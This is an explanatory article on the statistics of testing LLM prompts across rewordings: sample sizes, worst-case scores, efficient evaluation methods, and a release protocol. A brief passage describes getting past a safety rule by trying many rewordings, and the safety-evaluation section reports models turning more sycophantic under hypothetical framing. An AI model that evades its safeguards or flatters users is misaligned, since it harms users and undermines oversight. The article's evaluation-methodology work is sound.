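Some rewordings also change the task. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write about 5,000 versions of task instructions and checked them by hand. About 90% were correct for one set of tasks and 84% for another. The researchers concluded that hand-checking may be unnecessary, because removing the incorrect versions barely changed how models ranked. That is reasonable for comparing models, since every model gets the same incorrect instructions. But anyone trying to establish a failure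 rate below 3% can't ignore faults in 10% to 16% of the test cases.

### Many rewordings of one question

If a developer tested 30 rewordings of each of 100 questions and all 3,000 answers were right, it would still be wrong to report a failure rate below 0.1% for the task as a whole. Thirty rewordings of an easy question mostly show repeatedly that the question is easy.

Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. If each question has *m* rewordings and the outcomes of two rewordings of the same question have correlation ρ, then *n* answers are worth about

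*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 answers, 30 rewordings per question and a correlation of 0.5, that is 3,000/15.5, or about 194. A clean test also gives no information about ρ, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is therefore to count questions, not answers. A hundred randomly drawn questions with no failures support the claim that, with 95% confidence, at most 3% of such questions would have a failure among 30 rewordings.

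When there are failures, a statistical model can account for the correlation between answers to the same question. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) does this with generalized estimating equations, a form of regression. Ordinary regression would treat the answers as independent and make the results look more certain than they are.

If the developer has enough questions, it is better to draw a new question and a new rewording for every test. Three thousand such tests without a failure support an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for the task. The difficulty is usually finding 3,000 questions with known answers, since rewordings are easy to write.

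### Average, strict and worst-case claims

"The prompt is 90% accurate" can mean several things when the prompt's wording varies. Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting three figures: the share of questions a model gets right under every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it gets right under at least one. In an invented example, a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under all ten wordings, 30 right under five of the ten, and 10 right under none. The three figures are then 60%, 75% and 90%.

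The average is the right figure for estimating how many users will get a correct answer. The strict figure suits a product that must treat people alike however they word their prompts. The most generous figure shows what the model can do with the right wording, but a user who doesn't know the answer may not be able to tell which wording that is.

Testing more wordings makes the estimate of the average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. It also widens the gap between the strict and most generous figures, as well as the spread between formats, so a report of either figure needs to state how many wordings the researchers tried.

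Cao and colleagues proposed judging a model by the wording of each request on which it scores lowest, and averaging those scores. They also calculated what they would have found with fewer than their 11 wordings. The table gives the results for Llama 2 70B, as win rates in percent against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Wordings per request | Average worst score | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
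| 2 | 21.0 | 37.3 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 11.2 | 52.2 |
| 11 | 9.4 | 54.9 |

Scores change more slowly as wordings are added, and Cao and colleagues therefore consider ten paraphrases enough. But the worst score still fell by a third between five wordings and 11, so it is better to treat 9.4 as the worst of 11 than as the model's true lower limit. Eleven random wordings have only a 43% chance of including one from the worst 5% of all possible wordings, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 wordings.

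Chance also lowers the worst score. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time under every wording. If a tester runs each of 11 wordings once, there is a 98% chance that at least one answer will be wrong, even though no wording is worse than another. To show that a wording is actually worse, the tester has to run it several more times and compare it with the others.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. Gemma 1.1 7B had a higher average score than Llama 2 70B in the study (31.0 against 29.2) but a slightly lower worst score (8.7 against 9.4). Chance may explain gaps this small. Mizrahi and colleagues found a much larger contrast on a task about rhyming words. Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B scored highest, at 74%, when each model was given its best instruction, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all instructions.

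Mizrahi and colleagues therefore match the measure to its use. A developer who will put every request into one fixed template can look at the maximum, provided that fresh questions confirm it. A company describing a new model should report the average. For products where users write their own instructions, they propose a combined score,

maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)),

which penalizes a large gap between the two. For Falcon on the rhyming task, it is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. The score is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't correspond to a rate of success that any user would experience.

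Testing a random sample of prompts cannot establish the worst case unless there are few enough possible prompts to test them all. This matters most when someone is trying to make the model fail. If one in 10,000 random rewordings gets past a safety rule, ordinary users will rarely hit one that does, but an attacker who tries 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A bound on the failure rate for ordinary users also doesn't limit how often someone who chooses the wording deliberately will succeed.

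### Making broad tests affordable

Testing every question under every wording soon requires a very large number of answers. A task with 100 questions and 175 versions of the instruction needs 17,500 per model. Mizrahi and colleagues used two shortcuts when they tested OpenAI's models. In one, they estimated the average score across wordings by choosing a random instruction for each question, running the whole set, and repeating this 20 times. With 100 questions, that takes 2,000 answers.

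They searched for the best instruction by elimination, trying all the instructions on ten questions, the best 100 on another ten, and the best ten on the remaining questions. This takes 3,550 answers for the same task, about a fifth of the number needed to try every instruction on every question. With only ten questions, the first round may eliminate the best instruction by chance, but the search only needs to find a good one.

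The estimates also showed a bias in ordinary benchmarks, whose original instructions scored higher than the average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. A developer who tests only a carefully written prompt may likewise overestimate how well the model will do when other people write the instructions.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the accuracy of every template from a small share of the answers. Their method, PromptEval, borrows a formula from educational testing. In its simplest form, each template *i* has a quality θ<sub>*i*</sub>, each question *j* has a difficulty β<sub>*j*</sub>, and the probability of a right answer is

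1 / (1 + exp(−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − β<sub>*j*</sub>))).

If a template's quality is 1, the model has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method has three steps:

1. Collect a limited number of answers, always choosing a template and a question that have had few tests so far.
2. Find the qualities and difficulties that fit these answers best.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy by combining its real results with predictions for the questions it has not yet had.

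If a template got 12 of 16 questions right and the formula predicts an average of 70% on the other 84, its estimated accuracy is (12 + 58.8)/100, or 70.8%. Versions of PromptEval that also use features of the template's text, such as line breaks and colons, were usually more accurate.

PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of MMLU scores across 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. The middle of the distribution could often be estimated from 200 answers, but the extremes required more. This is a drawback for developers who care about performance on the worst 5% of templates, which Maia Polo and colleagues suggest as a measure of what users inexperienced at writing prompts will get.

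The simple formula also assumes that a template that is better on one question is better on all of them, which individual flips show is false. The errors partly cancel when the method averages over many questions, which is probably why it still estimates a template's overall accuracy well. But it is unsuitable for identifying which questions a template will get wrong.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, address how many wordings a test needs. They call an evaluation reliable if its results are within a chosen margin of the results for all possible wordings, with a chosen probability. They suggest a margin of one percentage point and a probability of 90%. Their recipe has four steps:

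1. Choose the margin and the probability.
2. Define the set of permitted variations, such as paraphrased instructions, other option markers or extra spaces.
3. Run a cheap reference model on many random variations, 100 in their tests, and find the smallest number whose average would have stayed within the margin.
4. Test the models of interest on that many random variations, and report the whole range of scores.

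The number of wordings to test differs greatly between models. On MMLU, the variance of accuracy across wordings reached 0.0031 for one model and was 0.0002 or less for the others. By the usual sample-size formula for a mean, estimating average accuracy to within one percentage point with 90% probability takes about 84 wordings at the first variance and six at the second. A fixed rule such as "always test ten wordings" would therefore be excessive for some models and far too lax for others.

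The third step is less reliable when its answer is close to 100. A sample of 95 variations is bound to resemble the 100 it came from, so it will seem adequate even if 100 are too few. The recipe also weights every variation equally, although users write some forms much more often than others.

Newer methods need fewer questions or repeated runs. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use other models' past results to choose the most informative questions, and match the precision of random sampling with up to five times fewer queries. This works best on public benchmarks, since other models have no past results on a company's own questions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a fixed number of runs between new tasks and repeats. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, it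 narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice as many outputs to match that.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends adding runs until the estimate reaches a precision chosen beforehand or the money runs out, so testers need not fix the number of runs in advance. A tester who instead stops as soon as the score looks good will overestimate how well the prompt works.

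Small tests are least dependable for picking a single winner. According to *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), even with 200 test examples, the most frequent winner came first in at most about 60% of evaluation conditions. Several leading prompts may be almost equally good, in which case the choice hardly matters, but the winner's score will still overstate its actual performance.

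### Research that relies on one prompt

Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, for instance to count how many posts on a website are hostile. Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts with one prompt and calls 12% of them hostile. The usual standard error is 0.3 percentage points. But if the results from equally reasonable prompts have a standard deviation of 2 points, the real uncertainty is about 2 points, and labelling a million posts would not reduce it.

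Using ten prompts, each on a random tenth of the posts, requires no more answers. The uncertainty due to the prompt falls to 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, and the total to about 0.7. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires the prompts in such an average to measure the same thing, so they must share a definition of a hostile post, an answer format and a scoring method. Averaging can't correct an error that all the prompts share, so the researcher still needs to compare some labels with careful human judgments.

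The same problem arises when one model grades another. Maia Polo and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 100 different prompts for judging the answers of four models of similar ability. Some prompts consistently led to higher grades, but not equally for every model, and the order of the four models changed in 36% of the prompts. A researcher who used only one of these prompts could have published any of several rankings, depending on which prompt they chose.

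Measuring how difficult individual questions are for a model takes even more prompt variations than measuring its overall score. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of solved examples, to measure how difficult each question was for each model. A single combination gave a poor measure for every model. The average over all 32 had a reliability of at least 0.85 out of 1 for every model that did better than guessing. By the standard formula for averages, a reliability of 0.85 with 32 combinations corresponds to only 0.15 with one.

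The feature that mattered most also differed between models. For the small Qwen2.5 0.5B, the number of solved examples explained 73% of the variance in accuracy between combinations, so a researcher who varied only the wording would have missed most of that variance.

### Safety evaluations

Safety evaluations are meant to measure whether a model lies, flatters users or helps with dangerous requests. Their results can influence whether a company releases a model, so it matters whether a score reflects the model or the test.

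A small project in 2026 reworded the prompts of three such tests, which measured honesty, attempts to persuade people, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It used 26 variations, from typos to changes of tone, on 14 models. Scores shifted in noisy and inconsistent ways. More capable models were not clearly steadier, and deeper changes did not clearly matter more than superficial ones. In the sycophancy test, though, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the original did. Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic.

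The project is fair evidence that wording can affect safety scores, but it gives little idea of how much. It had only seven original prompts and ran each variation four times, so in the two tests with yes-or-no scores, one different reply moved a prompt's result by 25 points. Making a case hypothetical also arguably changed the prompt's meaning, since a model may have good reason to treat a hypothetical case differently from a real one.

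*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds, which are programs that surround a model with extra instructions, steps or tools. It estimated how well the models' relative scores would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but with so few models the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Most of the variation came from models doing well on one benchmark and badly on another, so varying the wording alone would not have made the comparison reliable. Using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimate only to 0.51.

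In other cases, the text around the question is the main problem. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examined probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's hidden states. With one surrounding text, or wrapper, the reliability of comparisons between models was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

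Studies of what AI systems prefer face the same difficulty. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) separates differences in how models rank a set of outcomes into those that persist whichever method researchers use to ask and those that change with the method. If nearly all the variation is of the second kind, a statement such as "this model prefers outcome A" describes only how the model answers when asked in one particular way. The same calculation estimates how many methods a study would need for reliable results.

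### A protocol and the claims it supports

A developer can order these tests so that each supports a specific claim. The numbers below suit a prompt that can acceptably fail up to 3% of the time.

1. **Write down the claim.** State the task, the expected users, what counts as a failure and the highest acceptable failure rate. Fix the model version and settings. This supports no claim about performance yet, but it prevents the developer from choosing an easier target after seeing the results.
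2. **Check the scoring.** Read a sample of replies, including ones the program marked right. If people agree with the program, the developer can claim that its scores reflect correct answers on this kind of reply.
3. **Repeat the current prompt.** Run the same questions several times without changing anything. This shows how much the answers vary by chance, so that the developer doesn't blame the wording for all of it.
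4. **Choose a prompt on development questions.** Vary the instructions, layout and examples, and use a method such as PromptEval if there are many templates. The developer can claim that the winner did well on these questions, but its score is probably too high.
5. **Test the chosen prompt on fresh cases.** Draw at least 100 new questions, each in one wording from real users or people like them. If none fails, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3% for such users, this task and this model version. If one fails, the bound is 4.7%, and a second attempt needs a new sample.
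6. **Test important groups separately.** These might be people writing in a second language, or requests with long documents attached. Each group needs its own 100 clean cases for its own 3% bound. With five groups, a joint claim that all five are below the limit with 95% confidence takes about 150 cases each.
7. **Search for failures on purpose.** Try typos in numbers, unusual layouts, irrelevant text and hostile requests, and rerun anything that fails. A confirmed failure proves that a fault exists. Finding none supports only the claim that this particular search found none.
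8. **Keep testing after release.** Score a random sample of real requests each month, which replaces the assumption about how users write with evidence. After any change to the prompt or the model, repeat the scoring check and the tests on fresh cases, because the earlier bounds apply only to the old combination.
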